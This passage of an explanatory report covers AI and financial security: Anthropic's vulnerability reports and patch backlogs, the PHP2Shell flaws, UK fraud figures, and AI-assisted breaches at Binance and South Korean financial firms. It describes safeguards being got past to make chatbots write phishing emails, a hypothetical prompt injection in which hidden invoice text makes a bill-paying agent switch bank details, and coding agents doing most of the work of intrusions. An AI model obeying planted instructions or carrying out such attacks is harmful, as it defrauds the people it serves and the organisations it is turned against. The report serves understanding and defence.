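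The two columns are not strictly comparable. The May candidates came from Mythos Preview, while the November figures include findings from other Claude models, and Anthropic removed many duplicates from them before publication. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check, so some will be false alarms. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may not notice.

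In June the security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches "weird". In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he suspected that something was wrong with the data and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic's explanation at the time was that most of the 90-day periods had barely begun.

That explanation has since become less convincing, because the 90 days had run out by late August for everything reported up to 22 May. Even if all 629 patches belonged to that first batch, which is very unlikely, about 60% of the batch would still have no known patch in November. Anthropic's other explanation, that maintainers were already overloaded, fits the later figures better. When it expanded the scheme, Anthropic said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting patches installed.

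Flaws also wait in a queue before they reach the maintainers. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers through that route. Some of the rest duplicate known problems, and others are waiting because Anthropic and the firms lack the people to report them.

### What a backlog does over six months

The rate of fixing matters because unfixed findings accumulate. Suppose a firm receives 300 valid findings a month and can fix 100, so its backlog grows by 200 a month. If it doubles its rate to 200, the backlog still grows, but by 100 a month.

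| Fixed per month | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 200 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |

Doubling the rate halves the backlog and cuts the waiting time by three quarters. If the firm handles findings in order, one that arrives at the end of month six waits 12 months at 100 fixes a month (1,200 divided by 100) and three months at 200 (600 divided by 200). The firm would have to fix 300 a month to stop the backlog growing. To clear a backlog of 1,200 over the next six months, it would have to fix 500 a month.

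A sensible firm would fix the most serious findings first. If only 30 of the 300 are serious, a firm that can fix 100 can deal with all of those and leave the trivial ones for later. This is a good answer to the more alarming backlog figures, but it depends on the firm ranking its findings correctly, and better models make the ranking less reliable. A flaw that looks harmless because nobody can see how to exploit it may stop being harmless when the next model comes out, as happened with PHP.

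### Does an attacker need only one missed flaw?

The usual argument that AI favours attackers is that an attacker needs to find and use only one flaw that everyone else has missed, while defenders have to deal with far more flaws across their own systems and their suppliers' software. The Bank of England makes this argument and adds that the balance could shift towards attackers if models prove better at finding and exploiting flaws than at the slower work of checking, testing and safely fixing them.

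One reply is that defenders had the strongest models first and own the code, so they can search source code that outsiders never see and change it. Results from Mozilla and Claude Security's customers suggest that this is a real advantage. But it is smaller for a bank than for a software company, because a bank runs a lot of software that other people wrote and has to wait for their patches.

One flaw is also rarely enough for an attacker to steal money. The attacker has to get in, gain wider permissions and reach an important system without being noticed, and the defender may need to catch only one of those steps. Anthropic therefore recommends measures such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and detailed activity logs, which help even if a patch arrives too late. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also prioritises established basic security measures.

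The one-flaw argument therefore seems right about software but weaker about whole break-ins. It is hard to say how much weaker, because AISI's tests had no active defenders.

Anthropic expects the models to favour defence in the end, because developers will catch flaws before they release their software. That is plausible for new software, but it would do less to protect the old software that banks and others already run. Anthropic also regards the period before then as risky.

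### The three factors

In July the Bank said the balance between attackers and defenders depended on how much further the technology improves, how quickly criminals get hold of it, and how quickly firms adapt. Bailey gave the same three factors in his letter to the Treasury Committee.

Improvements in AI models can help one side more than the other. A model that gets better at writing exploits helps attackers most, while one that could reliably tell whether a patch will break a payment system would help defenders most. The most striking public results since July, such as GPT-6 Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system, have been in writing exploits. This may partly reflect what people choose to measure, because it is easier to score whether an exploit works than whether a patch is safe.

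The second factor is how widely these capabilities spread. The Bank judged that developers' restrictions and safeguards would probably delay misuse but not prevent it. Criminals could get around the safeguards, as AISI's experts did with GPT-5.5, take over a legitimate customer's account, abuse trusted access, or steal the model. In June the NCSC and its American, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand counterparts warned that frontier AI's cyber capabilities were developing over months, not years.

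Cost, one of the limits that Bailey listed in July, is a weaker barrier than it was. The Bank noted then that prices had been falling. Epoch AI's September paper, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If hacking followed the same trend, an attack that needed $10,000 of computing would need less than $800 a year later. The estimate is not about hacking, so this is only a rough guide, but cost looks like a barrier that lasts for months.

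Open-weight models matter most here because developers cannot recall them. The Bank's July report put them four to eight months behind the best closed models. If that is still right, an open-weight equal of April's Mythos Preview should have appeared between early August and early December 2026, so defenders should assume that their head start from April is over or nearly over. By the same estimate, an equal of GPT-6 Astra would follow between January and May 2027. The lag is a rough average, and a model that has caught up on general tests can still be behind on cyber tasks. However, the Bank also noted that open-weight models are cheaper to run, so they could become dangerous in practice before they fully catch up.

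Firms have most control over the third factor, their own speed. The Bank thinks giving a security team a frontier model is not enough, because delays from manual steps do more damage when attackers move faster. In the Bank's most favourable scenario, companies and important open-source projects fix flaws quickly enough to keep the backlog roughly stable. Anthropic's totals suggest that open-source projects are not fixing flaws even that quickly.

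### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The best-known race so far between defenders patching flaws and attackers exploiting them involved two flaws in PHP, nicknamed PHP2Shell. Under certain conditions, they let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

Two years earlier, after an outside audit in 2024, a PHP developer working without AI noticed the first signs of a problem in how the language handles memory. If a request hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. People could imagine an attack, but nobody found a concrete one, and more pressing problems came first. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking older software or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on one, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation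 has since called the delay "a structural failure".

On 30 July 2026 Calif, a security firm, began auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme. It worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Pearlman's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Twelve days after starting the audit, Calif reported a way to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, which suggests that two groups can now easily find the same flaw.

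The fix took ten weeks, even though the Foundation's security staff made it their top priority and eventually worked through weekends. It changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. AI had cut the time needed to find a working attack to less than two weeks, but it did not do the same for the patch. The Foundation uses AI to validate and group reports, but a person still works on every patch.

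The plan was to get fixes to the largest web hosts first and publish the patches at 14:00 UTC on 21 October. But the flaws' official identifiers began to circulate online a day early, at about 15:00 on 20 October, and Calif then mistakenly published a video of its own exploit. On the morning of the release, Chainguard, a software supplier, put out packages that already contained the fix.

An attacker may have known about the flaw before any of this. One of the decoy servers that Amazon runs to attract attackers recorded an attempt to exploit it on 17 October, according to a statement quoted by Tsai (2026) in *PHP2Shell*. More attempts came from 02:00 on 21 October, twelve hours before the patch. Amazon could not tell how the first attacker had learned of the flaw, or whether the attempts would have worked on real systems. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain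 isn't over*, thought that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

Organisations installed the patch unevenly. Some big hosts, such as DreamHost, updated their whole networks. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day. Others spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire (2026) noted in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers were also running outdated versions of PHP.

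Five days later, on 26 October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that the expected wave of break-ins had not come. A Dutch research group's sensors had logged more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, and the pace was rising. One researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks, but these were on decoy servers he had set up to be easy targets. Nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organisation, and Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its statement linking a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws.

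There were already real victims by then, though this emerged only later. On 25 October, Dream Research, a security firm, had found traces of what looked like an AI-assisted Chinese campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers, some belonging to an organisation linked to the US government. The attackers had combined a PHP flaw with a second exploit against the operating system, because the first alone would have given them only PHP's limited permissions. Tsai's updates on 13 November included the finding. The statement that no mass exploitation had been reported by 26 October was correct, but it described only what people knew at the time.

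Whittaker says it wasn't worse because the secrecy largely held and because, by luck, the flaws were hard to exploit. One explanation for the difficulty is that an attack needs several requests to land in the same place on the server, which is easy to arrange on a quiet test machine but hard on a busy website. But the head of Trail of Bits, another security firm, said his company had an unreleased exploit that worked on ordinary, busy servers. If so, a well-resourced attacker could presumably build one too.

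On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or had panicked. The known damage is small for software this widely used, but this depended on friendly researchers finding a working attack first and on the biggest hosts getting the patch early. Defenders had neither advantage with the next flaw, which also let attackers run code remotely and became public on 23 October, two days after the emergency patches. Almost four weeks later, on 19 November, PHP's developers were still preparing the fix, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*.

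## How are criminals using AI to defraud the public?

Criminals mostly use AI to improve existing scams. They copy people's voices, use chatbots to write to victims, and make fake videos of celebrities recommending investments. Police reports in which the victim identified the use of AI rose about fivefold in a year, from a very low base. Total fraud losses have risen much more slowly, and most organisations that count them do not record whether the criminal used AI.

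Few of these scams need a frontier model, because image generators and voice-copying tools were good enough well before Claude Mythos. The fraud figures are therefore weak evidence about the news that alarmed Bailey in April, but they are relevant to his separate warning that AI may make scams more convincing.

British statistics classify payment fraud by who makes the payment. In unauthorised fraud, a criminal makes it without the account holder's permission, for example with stolen card details. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. A bank's passwords and face scans can stop a stranger from making a payment, but they don't stop APP fraud because the real account holder completes the checks.

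### Investment scams and the Bailey adverts

Investment scams take more money than any other kind of APP fraud. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, recorded 14,893 cases in 2025, with losses of £221.5 million, or nearly £15,000 a case. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the criminal typically offers a high return on an investment such as cryptocurrency, gold or wine, and claims the opportunity is about to close. The first payment is often small, so the bank sees nothing odd in it. The victim may then see fake profits growing on a website and send more money.

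Criminals use deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people, to make public figures appear to endorse scams. Fraudsters can easily find the footage they need to imitate famous people. City of London Police found that investment fraud made up the largest share of the reports in which victims identified AI, and that victims commonly described videos of trusted public figures. One person invested after a well-known celebrity seemed to promote a scheme on social media. The fraudsters showed the victim apparent profits and encouraged further payments. The victim later found warnings that the video was probably AI-generated and linked to a scam.

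In June 2026, AI-generated images on X, Elon Musk's social network, showed Bailey himself fighting Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK. The images ran as advertisements that directed people to fraudulent websites, as Koopman recalled in October. Sir Keir Starmer held X responsible (Alencar, *Starmer*, 2026), and Farage condemned the adverts a day later (IBTimes UK, *Nigel Farage Slams Deepfake X Ads*, 2026). Bailey said the Bank had found it "very hard" to track down and remove the adverts.

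These images of a supposed fight between two men were presumably meant to look like a scandalous news story and attract clicks, rather than to serve as endorsements, leaving the website to persuade people to invest. Such a picture only has to hold someone's attention for a second or two, so it hardly matters if it looks fake on closer inspection. A forger could have made one by hand years ago, but would have needed skill and time for every new version. AI makes new versions quick and easy to produce, which may also explain some of the Bank's trouble, because a fraudster who loses one advert can post another from a different account.

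### Voices, romances and false identities

In an impersonation scam, the criminal poses as someone the victim trusts, often the bank or the police, and says that the victim must move money to a "safe account". In the business version, an employee receives an urgent payment request that seems to come from the chief executive. Voice-cloning software can use a recording of a person to generate any speech in their voice, and video tools can imitate a person's face. A cloned voice helps the criminal much more when the caller claims to be the victim's boss or daughter than when the caller claims to be a bank employee, where it adds little because the victim has never heard the employee's voice.

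According to UK Finance (2026), impersonation losses fell 12% in 2025, and losses to criminals posing as chief executives were £5.6 million, the lowest since 2021. Both would probably be growing if criminals were already using cloned voices on a large scale.

Some victims told the police they believed criminals had cloned voices to get through telephone banking security. Cloned voices may be doing serious harm in individual cases, but total losses to telephone banking fraud more than halved in 2025, to £7.9 million, the lowest figure UK Finance has ever reported. UK Finance credits voice-recognition software for the fall, and also notes that fewer people now bank by telephone.

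In a romance scam, the criminal slowly builds a relationship with the victim online, often through a dating site, and then claims to need money for something like a visa, a flight or medical treatment. UK Finance counted an average of 9.7 payments per case in 2025, more than for any other type of scam, and losses rose by 23% to £39.2 million. The time it takes to talk to each victim has always limited how many one fraudster can handle. A chatbot can keep up many conversations at once, in most languages and at any hour, so automation could change the economics of romance scams more than any other fraud.

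Phishing messages imitate a bank, a courier or a shop to trick the recipient into sharing card details or passcodes. Many card payments now require a one-time passcode, so a criminal who already has the card number must also get the code from the customer. The criminal then buys something online or adds the card to a digital wallet. UK Finance calls the use of stolen card details at a distance "remote purchase fraud". It recorded almost 3.2 million cases in 2025, 13% more than in 2024, with an average loss of £132.

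A language model can write fluent, personalised messages for almost nothing, and such cheap automation would produce a pattern of more victims losing smaller sums. Passcodes would also produce this pattern, and UK Finance thinks passcodes have reduced the loss per case. The case numbers are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

Fraudsters also need bank accounts to receive stolen money. They recruit people to lend them theirs, or open new ones under stolen or invented names. A bank that opens accounts online may ask for a photograph of an identity document and a selfie, and AI can help to fake both. In a "selfie injection", the criminal feeds a prepared image or video into the check in place of the camera's own input. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection and wrote a foreword to UK Finance's report, say that criminals now get past identity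 checks this way, but they give no figures for how often it works.

The figures on identity are mixed. Members of Cifas, a fraud prevention service, reported more than 444,000 cases to its national database in 2025, a record, and 72% involved identity fraud or the takeover of an existing account, according to FinTech Global's *UK fraud hits record high as AI accelerates crime*. They reported over 220,000 more in the first half of 2026. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that identity fraud rose by 9%, but filings for "false identity" fell by 35%. Either invented people are a smaller problem than the vendors suggest, or more of them are going undetected.

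A newer kind of fraud deceives the software the victim uses. The shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and its new owner took down the old website. Fraudsters set up copies to catch customers still looking for it. In June a scam-checking service found that ChatGPT was including some of these copies in its answers to shoppers, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the defence and security think tank RUSI.

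RUSI also describes how the same trick might work on an AI agent that pays a small firm's bills. In its hypothetical example, a fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent does so without the owner ever seeing the request. The market is still small. The department store John Lewis said AI agents accounted for 2.5% of searches, up from 0.3% a year earlier. If people hand more of their spending to agents, fraudsters will have a reason to study the agents' weaknesses, and it will be hard to distinguish fraud from hacking in such cases.

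### Which UK figures measure AI's part?

Most criminals do not use AI to defraud the public. UK Finance publishes the most detailed fraud figures, using data from the banks. In 2025 criminals stole £1.28 billion, 4% more than in 2024. Unauthorised fraud fell by 5% to £703.4 million, while authorised push payment (APP) fraud rose by 19% to £576.4 million. The number of cases reached a record of nearly 4.1 million, but each affected card or account counts as a case, so a person who loses money on two cards appears twice.

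UK payment fraud losses totalled £659.5 million in the first half of 2026, 8% higher than a year earlier, according to figures published in November (Business Quarter, *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m*, 2026). Authorised push payment (APP) fraud accounted for £316 million of this, up 22%, and unauthorised fraud for £343.5 million, down 2%. The number of APP cases rose by 25% to 138,345. APP fraud now makes up 48% of the money lost, compared with 35% in 2020.

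According to UK Finance, 66% of APP scam cases in 2025 started online and 17% by telephone or text, with small shares for email and other sources. The data have no category for AI, so a fake video on social media and an ordinary dishonest advert both count as "online".

The official crime survey covers more people because it interviews the public and includes fraud that victims never report. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) used it to estimate that there were 4.2 million incidents in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, up 31% from 3.2 million. About 3 million involved a loss, and victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of those. These headline estimates don't separate out fraud that used AI either, and the survey year ended about a year before the models of April 2026 appeared.

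Fraud reports in which the victim identified AI rose from 193 in 2024–25 to 956 in 2025–26, and the losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, according to City of London Police's first Report Fraud Annual Assessment. The assessment covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and draws on what victims told the national reporting service. The force's announcement gives the rise in reports as 395%, which fits the report totals, but RUSI quotes a figure of 370% from the full assessment.

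Even the higher total is tiny. Victims reported losing £879.8 million to investment fraud alone in 2025, according to Police Professional's *Rising cost of investment fraud revealed* (2026). If every pound of the AI-related losses had been investment fraud, it would have come to about 1% of that sum. (The two figures cover slightly different twelve-month periods. The investment total is also about four times UK Finance's, probably because victims tell the police about money that they lost through other channels, such as cryptocurrency.)

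The true share is almost certainly higher, because victims can report AI only if they notice it, and the best fakes go unnoticed. A well-written phishing email gives no sign of whether a person or AI wrote it. Some victims will also have wrongly blamed AI. The government says there is no failsafe way to tell whether AI made a piece of content (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*).

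The fivefold rise is hard to interpret for the same reason. People heard far more about deepfakes in 2025 than in 2024, and were probably quicker to suspect one. The police also replaced their old reporting service, Action Fraud, in the middle of the second year. Criminals very likely did use AI more, but the rise in reports is a poor measure of how much more.

Other organisations make stronger claims with less evidence. UK Finance said that AI had created a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals, and City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026) presented the rise in APP fraud as a result. The consumer group Which? (2026) said the same rise highlighted the growing sophistication of AI-driven scams. They may be right, but UK Finance's loss figures do not record whether criminals used AI in any of the cases.

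INTERPOL, the international police organisation, has estimated that financial fraud cost the world $442 billion in 2025 and that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods (Zawya, 2026). That ratio is hard to interpret because the gangs that buy AI tools may already have been making the most money.

### Do AI-run scams work better than human ones?

Controlled experiments can answer this question more directly than crime statistics can. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which 101 volunteers, split into four groups, received phishing emails. Of those who received a generic email, 12% clicked the link. The click rate was 54% for emails that human experts had tailored to the recipient, and also 54% for emails from an AI system that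 researched each person online and wrote the email by itself. When a human checked the same system's work, the rate was 56%.

The AI matched the experts without beating them. This still matters a great deal for fraud because using the AI costs much less than paying an expert. Criminals used to have to choose between sending a few carefully tailored messages and sending millions of crude ones. The models in the experiment are now old, so newer ones may well do better. However, clicking a link is only the first step towards losing money.

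In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) got commercial chatbots to write phishing emails despite their safeguards, then sent the emails to 108 older volunteers, and 11% fell for them. The experiment shows that ordinary chatbots can write effective phishing emails, but it does not show that those emails are more effective than ones written by a human fraudster.

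*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025) examined the use of AI in romance scams. Participants exchanged messages for a week with human operators and an AI agent, without being told which was which. They trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the humans. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of scam operations and concluded that 87% of the labour was routine conversation that a model could take over.

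Only a couple of dozen people took part in the week of messaging, so the gap between 46% and 18% could shrink a lot in a larger study. The study also differed from a real romance scam. No participant lost their savings, and a real scammer has months to work with and asks for something a sensible person would refuse. Still, the study weakens the assumption that a machine could not fake a relationship well enough to be useful to a criminal.

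### Has fraud grown with the technology?

A sceptic would say that fraud was already an industry before criminals used AI. Criminals ran compounds where trafficking victims worked from scripts, and UK Finance recorded more than 3 million fraud cases in 2020. Banks in the UK's open banking system, which lets customers pay from their accounts through other companies' apps, said in 2026 that fraud was becoming more sophisticated without changing fundamentally. They also said that its growth broadly tracked the growth in payments (Open Banking, 2026). If AI had transformed fraud, losses should have climbed steeply as the models improved.

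UK Finance's annual figures give this view a good deal of support.

| £ million | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost to APP fraud | 421 | 583 | 485 | 460 | 484 | 576 |
| Lost to unauthorised fraud | 784 | 730 | 727 | 709 | 744 | 703 |
| Unauthorised fraud that banks stopped | 1,616 | 1,365 | 1,168 | 1,252 | 1,510 | 1,681 |

Losses peaked in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. APP losses in 2025 were slightly below their 2021 level, even before allowing for inflation. Card fraud has also fallen as a share of card spending, from 0.063% in 2021 to 0.057% in 2025. Over those years AI models went from writing passable paragraphs to holding long conversations and producing convincing video.

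Losses count only the fraud that banks fail to stop, though, so they could stay flat while the attacks got worse. Adding the last two rows of the table gives a rough measure of attempted unauthorised fraud. It rose from £1.96 billion in 2023 to £2.38 billion in 2025, an increase of about a fifth. This is weak evidence against the sceptics, because the total was £2.40 billion in 2020.

The mix of scams has changed more than the total. UK Finance divides APP fraud into two groups. In the first, a criminal diverts a payment meant for someone genuine, such as a solicitor. This group's share of APP losses has fallen from over half in 2020 to under a quarter. In the second, the victim pays the person they intended to pay, but that person is a fraudster. This group includes investment, romance, purchase and advance-fee scams. In an advance-fee scam, the victim pays a fee to release a larger sum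 that does not exist. Losses in the second group rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million, and each of the four types reached a record.

Deepfake endorsements and round-the-clock chatbots should help most with this second group, so the shift is consistent with AI making a difference. But changes at banks could also explain it. Banks now check whether the account name matches the one the customer typed, and they show warnings before a payment. These measures catch diverted payments but do little for someone who is sure that the investment is real, so criminals would have moved towards the scams that still worked even without deepfakes.

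APP losses were 22% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but the timing makes this doubtful evidence of the acceleration that sceptics say is missing. The increase happened in late 2025, before Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 existed, and losses then levelled off. The percentage implies losses of about £259 million in the first half of 2025, which leaves about £317 million of that year's total for the second half, almost the same as the £316 million lost in the first half of 2026. The same calculation for cases gives roughly 137,000 in the second half of 2025, compared with 138,000 in the first half of 2026.

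This arithmetic is rough because UK Finance revises its figures, and because fake online shops may do more business before Christmas, which would make a flat first half worse than it looks. The figures also lag, since UK Finance records a loss when somebody confirms the fraud, and people can take years to accept that an investment or a romantic partner was fake. Many scams that began after April 2026 will not appear until 2027 or later.

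The evidence so far supports the sceptics' view that AI has not caused an explosion in British fraud losses, but AI has probably made existing gangs somewhat more productive, by an amount that nobody can yet measure. The National Assessment Centre, whose work informed the government's 2026 fraud strategy, found that criminals were increasingly using generative AI, and judged it likely that the threat from fraud had grown between 2023 and 2025.

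### AI in fraud detection

Banks used software to spot suspicious payments long before chatbots, and AI has made it more flexible. Older systems apply fixed rules, such as blocking any foreign payment above a certain size. Newer ones use the customer's history and what the bank knows about the receiving account to estimate the risk of each payment as it happens. Behavioural systems also track how somebody uses the app, because a thief with the right password may type or move around the screen differently from the account's owner. Some banks pool data so that they can spot accounts that have received money stolen from another bank's customers.

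UK Finance says the industry stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. This is the right figure for what detection saves, but AI does not account for all of it. The total covers every method banks use, including passcodes and alert staff, and £107 million of it came from stopping bad cheques. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what AI alone has saved.

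The proportion of fraud stopped is more informative than the total. In 2025 banks prevented about 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take through unauthorised fraud. In the first half of 2026 they stopped £810.5 million and lost £343.5 million, again about 70p in the pound, so neither banks nor criminals seem to have gained much advantage.

APP fraud is harder to detect because the customer is using their own phone and wants the payment to go through. The software has to infer that someone else is deceiving them, perhaps from hesitation on the payment screen or a run of growing transfers to a new account. Banks have started to receive real-time signals from mobile networks to help them detect this. In another trial, UK Finance shared intelligence with a large online platform, which then detected 30% more fraudulent adverts. That approach could stop scams like the one that used Bailey's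 face before anyone reaches the payment screen, but it relies on the platform to check its adverts.

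## Have criminals used AI to break into banks and other firms?

Yes, but the clearest cases are not the most expensive. In the autumn of 2026 an unidentified attacker broke into a series of South Korean financial firms and took personal records, almost certainly using AI agents. Weeks later thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The only AI known to have helped them was one of Binance's own tools. In both cases the attackers got in mainly by methods security staff have known about for years.

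### The first cases, in 2025

Anthropic published the first detailed accounts. In August 2025 it reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threaten to publish it. (A coding agent is a program in which a model writes and runs code by itself to reach a goal.) The criminal directed the model as it looked for ways in, collected passwords, helped decide which files to take and studied the victims' finances to set the ransom, which sometimes exceeded $500,000.

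In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including financial institutions, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. The group was spying, so it stole information rather than money. The model also produced false results, such as passwords that did not work, so the spies had to check its output. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to confirm its account.

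Anthropic could report both cases because the attackers used a model that ran on the company's computers, where it could see what they were doing and close their accounts. No company can monitor an attacker in this way if the attacker runs an open-weight model privately.

Attackers have since become faster. In September 2026, Google described an attacker who got into a cloud system and used AI to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours, according to *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (이, 2026), a Korean lawyer's column about the Binance theft.

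### The theft from Binance

Binance is the world's largest crypto exchange, where people trade cryptocurrency and often leave it for safekeeping. On 29 October 2026, thieves began emptying its "hot wallets", the stores of currency it keeps connected to the internet. Two days later, the FBI said North Korea was responsible (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The FBI named a hacking campaign it calls TraderTraitor. It also blames this group for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 and nearly $300 million from KelpDAO in April 2026 (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea rejects the accusation. The public mostly cannot check the FBI's claim, but the theft fits the group's record.

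Binance published its own account of the attack on 3 November. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (Reuters, 2026) and *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) summarised it. The attackers had been preparing since at least June.

| 2026 | What the attackers did | AI's known part |
|---|---|---|
| June | Got an engineer on the wallet team to install a tampered software tool through an online advert | None by the attackers, though the engineer had been trying to install an AI coding tool |
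| September | Offered a second engineer a job at a fictitious company, with a test assignment that contained malicious code | Unclear |
| 20 October | Used the second engineer's computer to take control of those of two wallet developers | They used one of Binance's internal AI tools |
| 29 October | Used one developer's computer and the other's login details to start the withdrawals | None reported |

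Binance noticed the June intrusion, replaced the device and changed the login details, but by then the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets. Landymore's headline blames the theft on employees who were "vibe coding", or letting AI write their software. This exaggerates the role of vibe coding, because the malicious code was hidden in an ordinary programming tool and the attackers still had four months of work to do.

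The sham job interview took the most effort. A supposed project director approached the second engineer through a genuine recruitment site, then passed the engineer on to a "human resources representative" and a "chief executive". The fraudsters shared a social media account containing personal photos and videos, and Binance called the deception more advanced than earlier ones. Landymore wondered whether AI had made the pictures, but this is unclear from Binance's report. Reuters describes a virtual meeting with the chief executive, while Landymore writes that the follow-up interview took place by text, which would not have required faking a face.

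The attackers first moved 233 million units of XRP, a cryptocurrency, out of five wallets in four minutes. They then took bitcoin and other currencies, and made their last transfer nearly four hours after the first. Suspending withdrawals did not stop them, and Binance had to invent procedures for cancelling the permissions the attackers had given themselves.

Authorities and private companies froze more than $2.7 billion, according to Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). By 12 November the US Justice Department had court permission to seize or restrain over $1.2 billion of this. That leaves about $3.6 billion that the thieves or their launderers may have kept. Binance has promised to repay its customers, so the company should bear the loss.

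### Was the victim's AI the only new thing?

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks criminals have used a firm's own AI to break into it. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he argued that the attack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. The other steps were a poisoned tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused login details and an overly broad permission, and "none of it required a model". He said experts had spent years asking what hackers could do with their own models, but few had asked what hackers could do with the models companies install for their staff.

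Segal has something to sell, since Cybore makes a system that looks for suspicious activity during video calls. But his main advice to companies doesn't require his product. He tells them to run unfamiliar code on a virtual machine, a simulated computer they can delete afterwards, which would defeat the fake-assignment trick even if nobody noticed it.

He is right that the attack did not need a model, but the attackers may still have used one. A model could have written the malicious code or the recruiter's messages, and it would be hard to tell from reading them later. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attackers destroyed their tools and traces as they went. The lack of evidence of AI use is therefore only a weak sign that they worked without it.

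It is also unclear how much Binance's tool contributed. According to public accounts, the attackers used it in reaching two more computers, but the accounts don't describe how. The tool may simply have had wide access to other machines, in which case an ordinary administrator's program with the same access would have worked just as well. If the attackers instead got the model to do something that a fixed program would have rejected, this was a new kind of attack. There had been a warning about such attacks the day before Binance published its report. An attacker can plant hidden instructions, as in RUSI's invoice example, or misuse an AI assistant's legitimate permissions. No public evidence shows that hidden instructions were used at Binance.

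Binance has since hired Google's security company Mandiant and two other firms to review its security procedures, according to *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026). The firms' findings could settle the question if Binance publishes them.

### AI agents at South Korea's banks

The South Korean attacks are much better evidence that criminals use AI to break in. They came to light on 30 September 2026. A week later, the known victims included at least seven financial institutions and 68,000 people (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). By 14 October, regulators had raised the count to 16 firms and about 100,000 records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The firms included banks, payment providers and cryptocurrency businesses. Regulators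 had checked 555 firms by 8 October, so some of the increase may have come from looking harder.

The attacker took names, contact details, incomes, loan limits and, in some cases, resident registration numbers, which are South Korea's national identity numbers. No loss of money was reported, but the stolen data could lead to fraud, because a caller who knows someone's income and loan limit can pass for their bank.

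Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese program for automated penetration testing (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*). It can scan a system for flaws and work out a route through them, which a human tester would otherwise do step by step. The security company CrowdStrike said that the attacker had used ARTEX with three models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, in separate Claude Code sessions (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). (People can connect Claude Code to other companies' models.) CrowdStrike thought the attacker might be a Chinese speaker who wanted money. As of 8 October, the police did not know whether they were looking for one person or a group.

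None of those three models is among the restricted ones, such as Mythos, that alarmed Bailey in April. AISI had found in July that earlier DeepSeek and GLM models were several months behind the best closed models. If CrowdStrike is right, keeping the strongest models from the public would not have prevented these attacks.

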